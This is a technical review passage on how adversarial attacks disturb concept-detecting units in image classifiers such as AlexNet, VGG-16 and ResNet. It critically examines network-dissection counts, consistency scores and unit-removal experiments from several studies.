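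Across the convolutional layers of all three networks, $\mathrm{CS}_1$ falls and $\mathrm{CS}_2$ rises as the level-and-consistency score increases. The more meaningful a unit seems on clean images, the less its most exciting adversarial images have to do with its concept and the more they have to do with the attacker's target.

Part of the fall in $\mathrm{CS}_1$ comes from how the score is calculated. If the adversarial images that activate a unit most were a random selection, spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, then without the WordNet weighting, a unit whose top clean images were also spread evenly would score 1, while one whose top clean images came from ten classes would score 0.1. Units with narrow preferences would therefore have a lower $\mathrm{CS}_1$ even if the attack had scrambled all units equally. The same effect would also lower $\mathrm{CS}_2$, but $\mathrm{CS}_2$ rises.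 That rise is the stronger evidence, and it means that attacks aimed at a class activate the units that prefer that class.

Dong and colleagues concluded that these units do not truly detect objects or parts, but respond to them only as "recurrent discriminative patches", meaning bits of image that recur in pictures of a class and help to tell it from other classes. The idea appears in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016), where it is less opposed to the view that units detect meaningful parts. On average, people judged 7% of the units in an AlexNet to respond to a nameable part of a given kind of object. Among the nine or so units that contributed most to recognizing that object, the share was 40%. A bird's head, for example, is both a nameable part and a patch that recurs in pictures of birds and distinguishes them. A unit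 that detects heads and one that detects useful patches may be impossible to tell apart on ordinary photographs, so adversarial images are a sensible way to separate them.

Later work explains such results in different ways. Bau and colleagues say attacks act on the few units important to a class, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attribute the effect of attacks to interference between features whose representations overlap in the network. Before choosing an explanation, we should ask how much the lists of images that excite each unit most can establish.

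### What the top of the list leaves out

A list of the 5,000 most exciting images out of 500,000 reveals little about the other 495,000. For a unit that responds to ten classes of bird, the 500 clean images that excite it most could be exactly the 500 photographs of those birds. The adversarial set contains 5,000 images of these birds and, if the attack's targets were spread evenly across classes, 5,000 images of other things that were altered to be classified as these birds. Hardly any image belongs to both groups, because Kurakin and colleagues observe that the least likely class is usually very different from the true one. Nearly 10,000 images are therefore candidates for the 5,000 places on the list.

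Suppose that the unit's peak activation was 52 on clean pictures of the ten birds. After the attack, it is 50 on pictures of these birds, 51 on other pictures altered to be classified as these birds, and below 10 on everything else. Images without a bird then fill the whole list. $\mathrm{CS}_1$ is close to 0 and $\mathrm{CS}_2$ is 1, the most extreme result possible, although the unit's response to birds has weakened by only 4%. The unit still separates the birds from the 490,000 images in the "everything else" group. The list would be the same if the activation on attacked birds had dropped to zero.

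The lists show that units with a concept respond strongly to images that lack it when an attack targets a class associated with that concept. This false firing is a loss of concept alignment, and it shows that the fault is not only in the later layers. The lists are much weaker evidence that the units stop responding to their concept where it is present. Dong and colleagues write that unit 147 does not fire on adversarial images of birds, but they give no activation values, and an image outside the top 1% can still activate a unit strongly.

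The paper's accuracy figures suggest that the networks keep some information about the original object. ResNet-18 almost never ranks the true class of an adversarial image first, but ranks it among the top five for 20% of them. The figure is 11% for VGG-16 and 3% for AlexNet, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The networks could not do this if the attack had erased all information about the object from their later layers, although that information may lie in combinations of units rather than in the bird units.

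Re-ranking the adversarial images after removing those aimed at the classes a unit responds to most would settle much of this. For a unit that detected birds before the attack, birds would fill the new list only if it still detected them. A simpler check would be to compare the unit's activation on each photograph of a bird before and after the attack. No one seems to have repeated the 2017 comparison with either check. In 2019 Dong and colleagues instead counted concept detectors with network dissection.

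Looking only at the images that excite a unit most is also misleading when the images are clean. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* describes an AlexNet unit, in a layer after the convolutional ones, for which 59 of the top 60 images show monarch butterflies. The network correctly classified 1,241 pictures of these butterflies, so the top 60 include fewer than 5% of them, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Comparing consistent top clean images with varied top adversarial ones therefore exaggerates how well the units matched concepts before the perturbation, and may also exaggerate how poorly they match them afterward.

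### How strong was the attack?

The attack penalizes large changes to an image but sets no fixed limit on them. The paper describes the perturbations as small and imperceptible but reports neither their size nor the value of $\lambda$. The settings suggest that the perturbations may have been larger than in most other studies. The researchers ran the Adam optimizer for 10 to 20 steps with a step size of 5. When the gradient is steady, Adam changes each pixel value by about the step size at every step, so without the penalty some values could have moved by 50 or more, assuming the usual scale from 0 to 255.

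Liu and colleagues did measure the changes. The root mean square change per value was about 23 for attacks on one network, with a step size of 4, and about 30 for targeted attacks on four networks, with a step size of 8 for each. They ran 100 steps and set the penalty to zero, so their images probably changed more than those of Dong and colleagues. Still, an attack with the common bound of 16 cannot exceed a root mean square change of 16. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out two standard measures of robustness. One is the average size of the perturbation needed, which evaluators usually want to know for defenses against attacks without a fixed bound. It would be useful here too, because if the perturbations were large, some of the disorder in the lists could come from damage to the images, and the Tsinghua experiment has no control with random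 noise of equal size. Damage alone would not explain why $\mathrm{CS}_2$ rises, because random noise has no target class.

### Distances in the whole layer

A separate measurement in the same paper avoids the problem of selection, because it uses all the adversarial images. It treats the activations of the last convolutional layer as one long list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and asks where an adversarial image lies relative to real images of its original class $y$ and its target class $y^*$:

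$$r_1 = \frac{\text{average distance from } \phi(x^*) \text{ to real images of } y}{\text{average distance among real images of } y}$$

$$r_2 = \frac{\text{average distance from } \phi(x^*) \text{ to real images of } y^*}{\text{average distance between real images of } y \text{ and of } y^*}$$

If an attack had no effect on the layer, both ratios would average 1. An $r_1$ above 1 means the image has moved away from its original class, and an $r_2$ below 1 means it has moved toward its target class. The researchers repeated the measurement after retraining the networks on adversarial images.

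| Network | $r_1$ | $r_1$ after retraining | $r_2$ | $r_2$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In the ordinary networks, the adversarial images clearly move toward the target class but move less far from the original class, by only 7% in AlexNet. This could happen if units for the target class become active while many units for the original class stay active, but other changes could produce the same distances. A ratio for the whole layer does not show whether a few units changed greatly or all of them changed slightly.

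Some change was also inevitable in ResNet-18, because each class score is a weighted sum of the average activations of the units in the last convolutional layer. The weights are fixed, so an attack cannot alter the prediction without altering some of these averages. The ratios show that the change is large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation within a class.

However, the adversarial images do not produce activations typical of their new class. Dong and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the layer's activations for real training images of each class, then checked how well an image fits the distribution of the class that the network predicts for it. Adversarial images typically fit worse than real ones. Given one of each, this test would pick out the adversarial image 82% of the time in AlexNet, 85% in VGG-16 and 93% in ResNet-18.

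### Retraining the units to be consistent

If units respond to the wrong things under attack, perhaps training can correct them. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the three networks on clean and adversarial images together, with an additional term in the loss that penalizes any difference between the two in the last convolutional layer:

$$\alpha\, \ell(y, f(x)) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell(y, f(x^*)) + \beta\, \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|_2^2$$

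with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. They call the last term a consistent loss. It goes beyond ordinary adversarial training, which requires only that the final answer be right and leaves the units free to vary. To make the adversarial images during training, they used a targeted version of FGSM with ten small steps.

The retrained networks were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, but the lists of images that excited each unit most changed more. Adversarial images that excited a unit now resembled the clean images that excited it most, $\mathrm{CS}_1$ stayed high for units with high level-and-consistency scores, and $\mathrm{CS}_2$ stayed low. The distance ratios in the table above moved closer to 1. Both are now slightly below 1, which would also happen if the retrained layer responded a little more weakly to adversarial images than to clean ones.

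These gains are hard to interpret, because the researchers tested the retrained networks on the same 500,000 images as before, which came from an attack on the old weights. The paper's appendix includes a test with new perturbations, computed separately for each network with FGSM. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly before and after retraining.

| Network | The existing 500,000 images | New FGSM images, $\varepsilon = 1$ | New FGSM images, $\varepsilon = 5$ |
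|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.3 → 41.4 | 9.0 → 21.2 | 0.4 → 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.3 → 45.7 | 15.1 → 47.7 | 2.0 → 10.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.02 → 46.4 | 4.4 → 20.7 | 0.6 → 3.6 |

The retrained networks recovered much of their accuracy on the old adversarial images. They still misclassified about 90% to 96% of images under a new single-step attack with a bound of 5, which is weak by current standards. Carlini and colleagues call tests with attacks not adapted to the defense "of very limited utility", and the same reasoning applies to the units. The units' improved scores show that they resist perturbations designed for different weights. The researchers computed $\mathrm{CS}_1$ and $\mathrm{CS}_2$ only on the old images, so it is unknown whether the units would resist perturbations designed for their own weights. The experiment also lacks two comparisons. One is a network fine-tuned for as long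 on clean images alone, which might already have resisted many of the old attacks. The other is a network trained with $\beta = 0$, which would show what the consistency term contributes.

The paper's last experiment measures how much each unit influences a single prediction by removing units one at a time from the retrained VGG-16 and recording how much the class probabilities change. The network classifies one adversarial image of a bulbul, a songbird, as "moving van", even though a unit that responds to birds is active and is among the two with the most influence on the output. This is only one example, but it matches the possibility that Dong and colleagues had rejected for ordinary networks, in which a unit keeps its concept and the error arises later in the network.

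## The 2019 count of concept detectors on clean and adversarial images

Network dissection scores a unit on every image in a collection, which avoids the main weakness of judging the unit by the images that activate it most. In 2019, Dong and colleagues applied the method to adversarial images in a short paper with the same title as their 2017 preprint. They dissected each network on the clean images in Broden and then on adversarial versions of them, counting the units that matched a concept each time. This is the most direct test so far of whether units keep their concept alignment under attack. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 had only about a fifth as many concept detectors on the adversarial images as on the clean ones, while AlexNet had about three quarters as many.

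### The two counts

The researchers tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet, and an adversarially trained version of each. They perturbed the Broden images with the iterative least-likely class method, separately for each of the six networks. The attacks on the adversarially trained networks therefore used those networks' own weights, unlike the attacks on the retrained networks of 2017.

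The table gives the percentage of units that match a concept in each category, on clean images and then on adversarial ones. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of the other six.

| Network | Color | Texture | Material | Scene | Part | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.4 → 0.4 | 13.3 → 12.1 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 6.6 → 5.5 | 17.2 → 10.2 | 38.7 → 28.6 |
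| VGG-16 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 11.9 → 2.9 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 0.2 | 10.2 → 3.3 | 34.6 → 6.4 | 62.4 → 13.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 12.7 → 4.3 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 5.9 → 0.6 | 4.3 → 1.0 | 33.8 → 6.1 | 57.5 → 12.2 |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 0.4 → 0.4 | 20.7 → 18.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 16.4 → 11.3 | 42.2 → 35.2 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 0.2 → 0.4 | 18.0 → 14.1 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 5.7 → 1.4 | 8.6 → 6.4 | 30.9 → 17.4 | 64.6 → 40.3 |
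| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.2 → 0.2 | 21.3 → 15.0 | 1.6 → 0.4 | 6.1 → 1.2 | 6.8 → 3.1 | 33.8 → 6.8 | 69.8 → 26.7 |

The paper doesn't name the layer, but every percentage corresponds to a whole number of units out of 256 for AlexNet and 512 for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the sizes of their last convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the number of object detectors fell from 177 on clean images to 33 on adversarial images, and the number of scene detectors fell from 24 to 1. The number of object detectors fell from 173 to 31 in ResNet-18 and from 44 to 26 in AlexNet.

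Texture detectors survived somewhat better than object detectors. AlexNet kept 31 of its 34 texture detectors, but VGG-16 kept only 15 of 61, so the loss was not limited to detectors of complex concepts. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar difference when they attacked the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier directly. They could change every object, part, scene and material label, but not every texture or color label.

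These are net changes, because some units may have become detectors only on the adversarial images. Since each unit gets at most one label, the counts still give a minimum for the loss. VGG-16 had 319 detectors on clean images and 67 on adversarial ones, so at least 252 of the original 319 stopped being detectors. The paper also doesn't report whether units that remained detectors kept their labels. This matters most for AlexNet, which went from 99 detectors to 73. Anywhere from none to all of those 73 could still match their original concepts.

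The paper gives no IoU values either. If it used the usual cut-off of 0.04, a unit whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.035 counts as one lost detector, and so does a unit whose IoU drops from 0.25 to 0.01. If most detectors started just above the cut-off, a moderate loss of alignment could have produced the steep fall in the table.

### Threshold, attack strength and noise

The short paper doesn't state whether the researchers recomputed each unit's activation threshold on the adversarial images. If they ran the method of Bau and colleagues unchanged on an altered copy of Broden, they would have recomputed the thresholds, and uniformly weaker activations could not explain the lost detectors. If they kept the thresholds from the clean images, weaker activations could explain part of the drop.

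Dong and colleagues also do not report the strength of the attack on Broden. The original version by Kurakin and colleagues takes the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps, which is 5 steps for a bound of 4 and 20 for a bound of 16. Because the method causes errors on most images even at small bounds, a high error rate would not reveal which bound Dong and colleagues used.

The bound affects how surprising the result is. In a separate test of accuracy on ImageNet, Dong and colleagues used FGSM with a bound of only 1. If a change of that size also removed four fifths of the detectors in VGG-16, those units would be extremely fragile. With a bound of 16, the same loss would be less surprising, since random noise of that size might remove some detectors too. The experiment has no noise control to test this.

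### Ambiguous neurons and the consistency score

The researchers call a neuron ambiguous if it fires for various unrelated concepts. Their example is a neuron that responds to parrots in ordinary photographs but also fires for adversarial images of quite different things. They call such images singular points, and they call a neuron consistent if singular points are hard to find, so a neuron's status depends on how thoroughly someone searches. A neuron could seem consistent under an attack on the network's output but ambiguous under an attack on the neuron itself.

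To measure consistency, they start with the probability that an image contains a concept, given that it activates the neuron:

$$\mathrm{consis}(n, c) = \Pr(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n)$$

They combine these probabilities with the formula of the 2017 level-and-consistency score, but now also calculate the result on adversarial images alone. They use the ImageNet validation set, with its class labels as concepts, and an untargeted FGSM attack. The table shows averages for the last convolutional layer.

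| Network | Clean | Adversarial | Clean, after adversarial training | Adversarial, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 | 0.0116 | 0.0161 | 0.0121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 | 0.0187 | 0.0287 | 0.0220 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 | 0.0133 | 0.0251 | 0.0206 |

A unit that fires equally often for $N$ unrelated classes, and for nothing else, scores $1/N$. The average ResNet-18 score is therefore equivalent to a unit firing for about 38 unrelated classes on clean images and about 75 on adversarial ones. For VGG-16, the numbers are about 34 and 53. These equivalents are rough because related classes raise the score.

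Averages this low suggest that many units were mixed even before the attack. The attack made them more mixed, which agrees with the false firing in the 2017 experiment. But consistency is different from concept alignment. A unit would keep about the same score if it switched completely from parrots to trucks, or if it stopped responding to most parrots but fired for nothing else. The Broden count would not show the switch either, but it can show the lost responses to parrots.

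### Training the units to resist

Like the 2017 version, the adversarial training in the 2019 paper aims to protect both the classification and the activations. Ideally, it would minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x^* \in S(x)} \ell(\theta, x^*, y) + \max_{x' \in S(x)} d\left(\phi_\theta(x), \phi_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

where $\phi_\theta$ gives the activations of the chosen layer, $d$ is a distance between two sets of activations, and $S(x)$ contains the allowed adversarial versions of $x$. The first term uses the image that most increases the classification error, and the second uses the image that most changes the activations. These may be different images, but the researchers generated only the first and used it for both terms, to keep the computation simple. They also computed it with a single FGSM step, whereas the 2017 paper used ten smaller ones. The units therefore never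 trained against the perturbations that would disturb them most.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 6 to 12 percentage points. Under FGSM with a bound of 1, it raised accuracy from 4–9% to 17–28%. In the Broden count, the adversarially trained VGG-16 kept more than half of its object detectors, while the ordinary version kept less than a fifth.

ResNet-18 seems to have gained the most from training on the consistency score. Its average score fell by 18% on adversarial images, compared with 49% before training. But its object detectors still fell from 33.8% to 6.8% of units, almost as much as without training. Texture detectors account for about three quarters of its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-18 on adversarial images.

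The difference between the two attacks may explain this. The researchers computed the consistency score using FGSM, which they also used in training, but perturbed the Broden images with an iterative attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that training on single-step attacks leaves networks less robust to iterative ones. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes an extreme case, catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network can quickly lose all its accuracy under PGD during FGSM training.

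Tests with FGSM can also make such networks look better than they are. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes a network trained on FGSM images that correctly classified 77% of clean images but 86% to 89% of FGSM images. Because FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, the network could learn to identify the label from the perturbation. Dong and colleagues' networks, however, remained far less accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

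Catastrophic overfitting explains at best part of the ResNet-18 result. The adversarially trained version had 70% as many texture detectors under the iterative attack as on clean images, compared with 34% for the ordinary version, so adversarial training evidently gave some units lasting protection. The paper doesn't report accuracy under an iterative attack, which would have shown whether the whole network had lost its robustness.

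### A second count in 2022

Dong, Su and Zhu (2022) report a second count, with different numbers, in a longer article in Chinese, *Interpretability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks With Adversarial Examples*. They also included the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 and a VGG-16 trained on photographs of places. The table compares the percentages of object detectors on clean and adversarial images in the two papers.

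| Network | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2 → 10.2 | 6.1 → 2.3 |
| VGG-16 | 34.6 → 6.4 | 14.7 → 5.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8 → 6.1 | 14.1 → 4.8 |
| Inception-v3 | | 23.6 → 6.7 |
| VGG-16 trained on places | | 16.7 → 6.8 |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 16.4 → 11.3 | 7.8 → 6.3 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 30.9 → 17.4 | 16.2 → 14.8 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 33.8 → 6.8 | 17.2 → 15.3 |
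| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | | 25.3 → 15.4 |

The ordinary networks again lost most of their object detectors (59% to 72%), and the loss also occurred in networks not trained on ImageNet. Losses of other detectors were smaller than in 2019. Texture detectors in VGG-16 fell only from 13.2% to 9.5% of units, and the total over all categories fell by about half, compared with four fifths in 2019.

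One reason may be that the 2022 figures cover several layers. They include values of 0.1%, which are impossible for a single layer of 256 or 512 units because one unit is 0.4% or 0.2% of the layer. Earlier layers have many texture detectors and few object detectors, which would explain why the percentages for objects are lower even on clean images. If this is right, the smaller loss of texture detectors suggests that attacks disturb the earlier layers less.

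In the 2019 count, AlexNet lost only 41% of its object detectors, compared with 82% in the other two networks. Its predictions were no harder to change, as its accuracy under FGSM was about the same as ResNet-18's. Depth may explain the gap. AlexNet has 5 convolutional layers, while VGG-16 has 13 and ResNet-18 has 17, so a perturbation has fewer layers in which to grow before it reaches the last one. The distances measured in 2017 fit this explanation, since the attack moved AlexNet's activations the least from those of the original class. But in 2022 AlexNet lost 62% of its object detectors, close to the 65% in VGG-16 and 66% in ResNet-18, so the 2019 gap may have depended on the attack or the choice of layer.

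The 2019 and 2022 results differ most for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which lost 80% of its object detectors in 2019 and only 11% in 2022. Counting more layers cannot easily explain this. The 138 object detectors lost from the last layer in 2019 would make up 3.5% of the network's approximately 3,900 convolutional units, but the total loss in 2022 was only 1.9 percentage points. Either the network or the attack was probably different.

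The accuracy figures suggest that the adversarially trained AlexNets in the 2019 and 2022 papers were different networks. The 2022 article reports an accuracy of 49.89% on clean images and 21.16% under FGSM, the same values that Dong and colleagues reported in 2017 for the network they trained with ten-step attacks. The 2019 network scored 43.92% and 17.45%. If the 2022 ResNet-18 also came from ten-step training, its better result would support the view that single-step training caused the worse result in 2019. However, the 2017 paper gives the matching accuracies for an FGSM bound of 1, and the 2022 article gives them for a bound of 4. At least one of these bounds must be wrong, unless the two papers use different scales.

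Both counts come from the same group, which doesn't seem to have released its code, and no one else appears to have repeated them. The closest follow-up is *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), which associates units with classes instead of concepts and measures how their average activation changes under attack. Successful attacks raised the activation of units important to the wrongly predicted class and lowered it in units important to the true class, and either change could lower a unit's IoU.

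## Two experiments that followed known detectors through an attack

The 2019 count showed how many detectors disappear on attacked images, but not how individual detectors change. A bird unit might respond less to birds, start to respond to other things, or both. Xu and colleagues (2019) studied this in a ResNet-152, and Bau and colleagues (2020) in a VGG-16 scene classifier. Both groups labeled units on clean images and then compared the units' responses before and after an attack. Neither group calculated IoU on the attacked images, so their results show which units an attack disturbs and in which direction, but not how much concept alignment those units lose.

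### Sensitive units and interpretable units

Xu and colleagues asked whether the units that an attack disturbs most are also the ones that best match human concepts. They used untargeted PGD to make an adversarial version $x'$ of each Broden image $x$, and defined the sensitivity of unit $k$ as

$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[\|M_k(x) - M_k(x')\|_2\right]$$

The norm is the square root of the number of pixels at which the two masks differ. If a unit fires on 300 pixels of a clean image and 200 pixels of the attacked version, with 100 pixels in common, the masks differ at 300 pixels and the image contributes 17.3 to the average. The researchers compared masks rather than activations because activations typically differ in size between layers. Their notation implies that they applied the threshold from the clean images to the attacked ones, so a unit whose response merely weakens also counts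 as sensitive.

They measured interpretability on clean images, as the unit's mean IoU over all concepts in the set $C$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}$$

They chose the mean because one unit may detect several concepts, but the mean can rank a unit that detects no concept above one that does. A unit that has an IoU of 0.2 with birds and 0 with Broden's other 1,196 concepts averages 0.00017. A unit that has an IoU of 0.01 with each of 50 concepts and 0 with the rest averages 0.00042, although it detects none of them.

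To test for a link, the researchers added up the interpretability of the $N$ most sensitive units in a layer and compared the total with that of $N$ random units. The p-value is the probability that a random set would score at least as high. They repeated the test for six values of $N$ between 10 and 100, in layers with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units. The p-value was below 0.05 in most cases. The link was stronger in the two deeper layers and became more significant as $N$ increased.

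A low p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. Suppose the most sensitive units are, on average, half a standard deviation more interpretable than the rest of the layer. With 10 sensitive units, the p-value would be about 0.06. With 100, it would be below one in a million, because random variation averages out in larger sets.

The comparison between layers has a similar problem. The 100 most sensitive units are 39% of the shallowest layer tested but 5% of the deepest. If sensitivity follows a bell curve, the top 5% average about two standard deviations above the mean, and the top 39% about one. The deeper layers would therefore show a stronger link even if sensitivity and interpretability were equally correlated in every layer. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that attacks change the shallow layers too subtly for the difference to show up, and both explanations may be correct.

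They also report that most of the 100 most sensitive units are interpretable. This alone doesn't show that sensitive units are unusually interpretable. On clean images, 57.5% of all units in the ResNet-18 from the 2019 count were concept detectors, so most of a random 100 would have been interpretable too.

### Suppression and promotion

Xu and colleagues examined how individual detectors responded to targeted attacks on single images. One attack made the network classify a photograph of a table lamp as a "studio couch", and another made it classify an airliner as a "seashore". In the last of the four layers, units labeled lamp and airplane responded less after the attacks, while units labeled sofa and beach responded more. Xu and colleagues call this a promotion-suppression effect.

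Results in the early layers were mixed. A unit that detects orange responded less to the lamp image after the attack, which the researchers link to the color of lamplight. A unit that detects blue responded about equally to the airliner image before and after the attack. The researchers attribute this to blue suiting both the original class and the target, since sky and sea are both blue. An attack may not change a detector's response if its concept is equally useful for both classes.

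These are two selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often the pattern occurs. Some of the promoted units may also have been responding to objects that were actually in the image. A photograph of a table lamp could easily include part of a sofa, and a stronger response from the sofa unit might then even raise its IoU.

The idea of promotion and suppression comes from an earlier part of the paper, which concerns pixels. The researchers divided each adversarial image into small regions and removed the perturbation from one region at a time. They recorded how much the raw score of the true class then rose ($d_0$) and how much the score of the target class fell ($d_t$). The ratio

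$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

is above 1 if the perturbation in that region does more than twice as much to promote the target as to suppress the true class, and below −1 in the opposite case.

Suppression alone seems to be an inefficient way to change a prediction. When the researchers restricted an attack that changed the prediction from "flatworm" to "knot" to the part of the image that mattered most for "flatworm", it needed much larger changes, with a maximum of 1.2 per region instead of 0.25. The unrestricted attack had worked largely by strengthening the evidence for a knot elsewhere in the image.

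### Removing units from a scene classifier

A change in a unit's response affects the prediction only if the network uses that unit. Bau and colleagues tested this on clean images before they studied attacks. Their VGG-16 sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They removed units by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. The accuracy measure gives that scene and the others equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

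For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the percent accuracy after removing different sets of units.

| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

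If the intact network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, 81.4% means it recognizes about 63 of every 100 ski resorts. Without the four units it would recognize about 28, and without the twenty about 7. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changes, so the loss is specific to a few of them.

Other classes depend on a few units in the same way. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate validation images, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images.

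*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar pattern in another network. When the researchers silenced a group of face-selective units, recognition worsened more for image categories that activated those units more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces.

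### From ski resort to bedroom

Bau and colleagues then used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the network classify a picture of a ski resort as a bedroom. For the four most important units of each class, they compared the peak activation (the highest value anywhere in a unit's map) before and after the attack. The snow, mountain, house and tree units weakened. The units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in places where the picture shows none of these.

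This example rules out the possibility that every detector keeps working and the error arises only in later layers. The 2017 experiment had shown false firing but gave no activation values for units whose concept was still present. Here the same attack caused false firing and also changed the activations of units whose concept was still present, all in one image. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so these changes probably didn't result from an unnecessarily strong attack.

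However, a unit's peak doesn't determine its IoU. Suppose a snow unit counts as firing wherever its activation exceeds 20. If its peak falls from 60 to 40, it may still fire on much of the snow, but if the peak falls to 15, it no longer fires. A bed unit with the same threshold whose peak rises from 5 to 15 would not count as firing before or after the attack, although later layers would receive a stronger signal from it.

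Across 1,000 images attacked toward various wrong classes, the units whose peaks changed most were those most important to the original and target classes. As in the 2017 experiment, some change in the last convolutional layer was inevitable, but the attack did not spread it evenly over all 512 units, as it could have. The average change is computed from absolute values, so it mixes weakened units with strengthened ones. It also gives more weight to units with large activations, so a drop from 60 to 48 counts four times as much as a drop from 15 to 12, although both are 20%.

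### Importance as a common cause

A unit's importance to the prediction could explain why the most sensitive units in the ResNet-152 were also the most interpretable. In the scene classifier, units that rank among the four most important for many classes have a higher IoU with their concept than units that are important to one class or none. The attack also changes important units most. If both patterns hold in the ResNet-152, importance could make units both interpretable and sensitive, even if matching a concept does not itself make a unit vulnerable.

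Neither study compared units that are equally important but differ in IoU. If the link between sensitivity and interpretability disappeared in that comparison, importance would explain the link.

Xu and colleagues' sensitivity calculation could also contribute. Suppose one unit fires on 10,000 pixels of a single image, another fires on 100 pixels in each of 100 images, and an attack stops both from firing. Because of the square root, the first unit's differences add up to 100 and the second's to 1,000, so the second counts as ten times as sensitive although both lost their whole response. If units that fire on many images also tend to have a higher mean IoU, the calculation alone would link sensitivity to mean IoU.

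Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured the link between sensitivity and importance directly. They defined sensitivity as the average absolute change in a unit's activation map, and importance as the unit's activation on the adversarial image multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target class. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across target classes. The results were similar for a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

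This correlation is moderate, and part of it may come from the definitions, because a unit with large activations will tend to score high on both measures. A second test is more convincing because it uses clean images. The researchers gradually scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive tenth of the VGG-16's units. When the outputs reached about 70% of their original values, the network could no longer classify clean images. Scaling down an equal number of less sensitive units had little effect. The units that attacks change most are therefore ones that the network relies on for clean images, which supports importance as the common cause.

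Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks with different targets disturb largely the same units in the early layers but different ones in the deep layers. This finding fits the lamp and sofa units better than the orange and blue units, because it implies that the early units' response should depend little on the target. The disturbance also grows with depth, relative to the original activation. Under PGD with a bound of 1, the total change in the VGG-16 was 0.47 times the original activation in the tenth convolutional layer and 1.08 times in the thirteenth. At a bound of 8, the figures were 1.18 and 1.88. This growth supports the view that the weaker link in the shallow layers of the ResNet-152 is at least partly real.

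### Do these changes cause the error?

If changes in a few units cause the misclassification, preventing those changes should restore the right answer. Xu and colleagues tested this by removing 10 sensitive, interpretable units from the last convolutional layer of their network. This is cruder than the cleanest test, which would be to put a unit's original activations back while the network processes the attacked image. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent on clean images and under PGD with different numbers of steps.

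| Units removed | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 41.7 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 10 random units | 77.0 | 40.5 | 28.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 sensitive units | 75.9 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 33.6 |

Removing fewer than 1% of the layer's 2,048 units doubled the network's accuracy under the strongest attack, while removing random units did not help. This suggests that the sensitive units contribute to the error. But accuracy was still falling between 50 and 100 attack steps, so a longer attack might have erased more of the gain. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers computed new perturbations for the network without these units, which matters here as it did for the retrained networks of 2017.

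*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* describes a related defense that brought much smaller gains in more thorough tests. It runs the network once to predict an image's class, then again with only the units most important to that class. Against the worst of nine attacks for each image, three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks gained 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. The small gain doesn't prove that changes in the other units are harmless, because the method keeps the wrong units when the first prediction is wrong.

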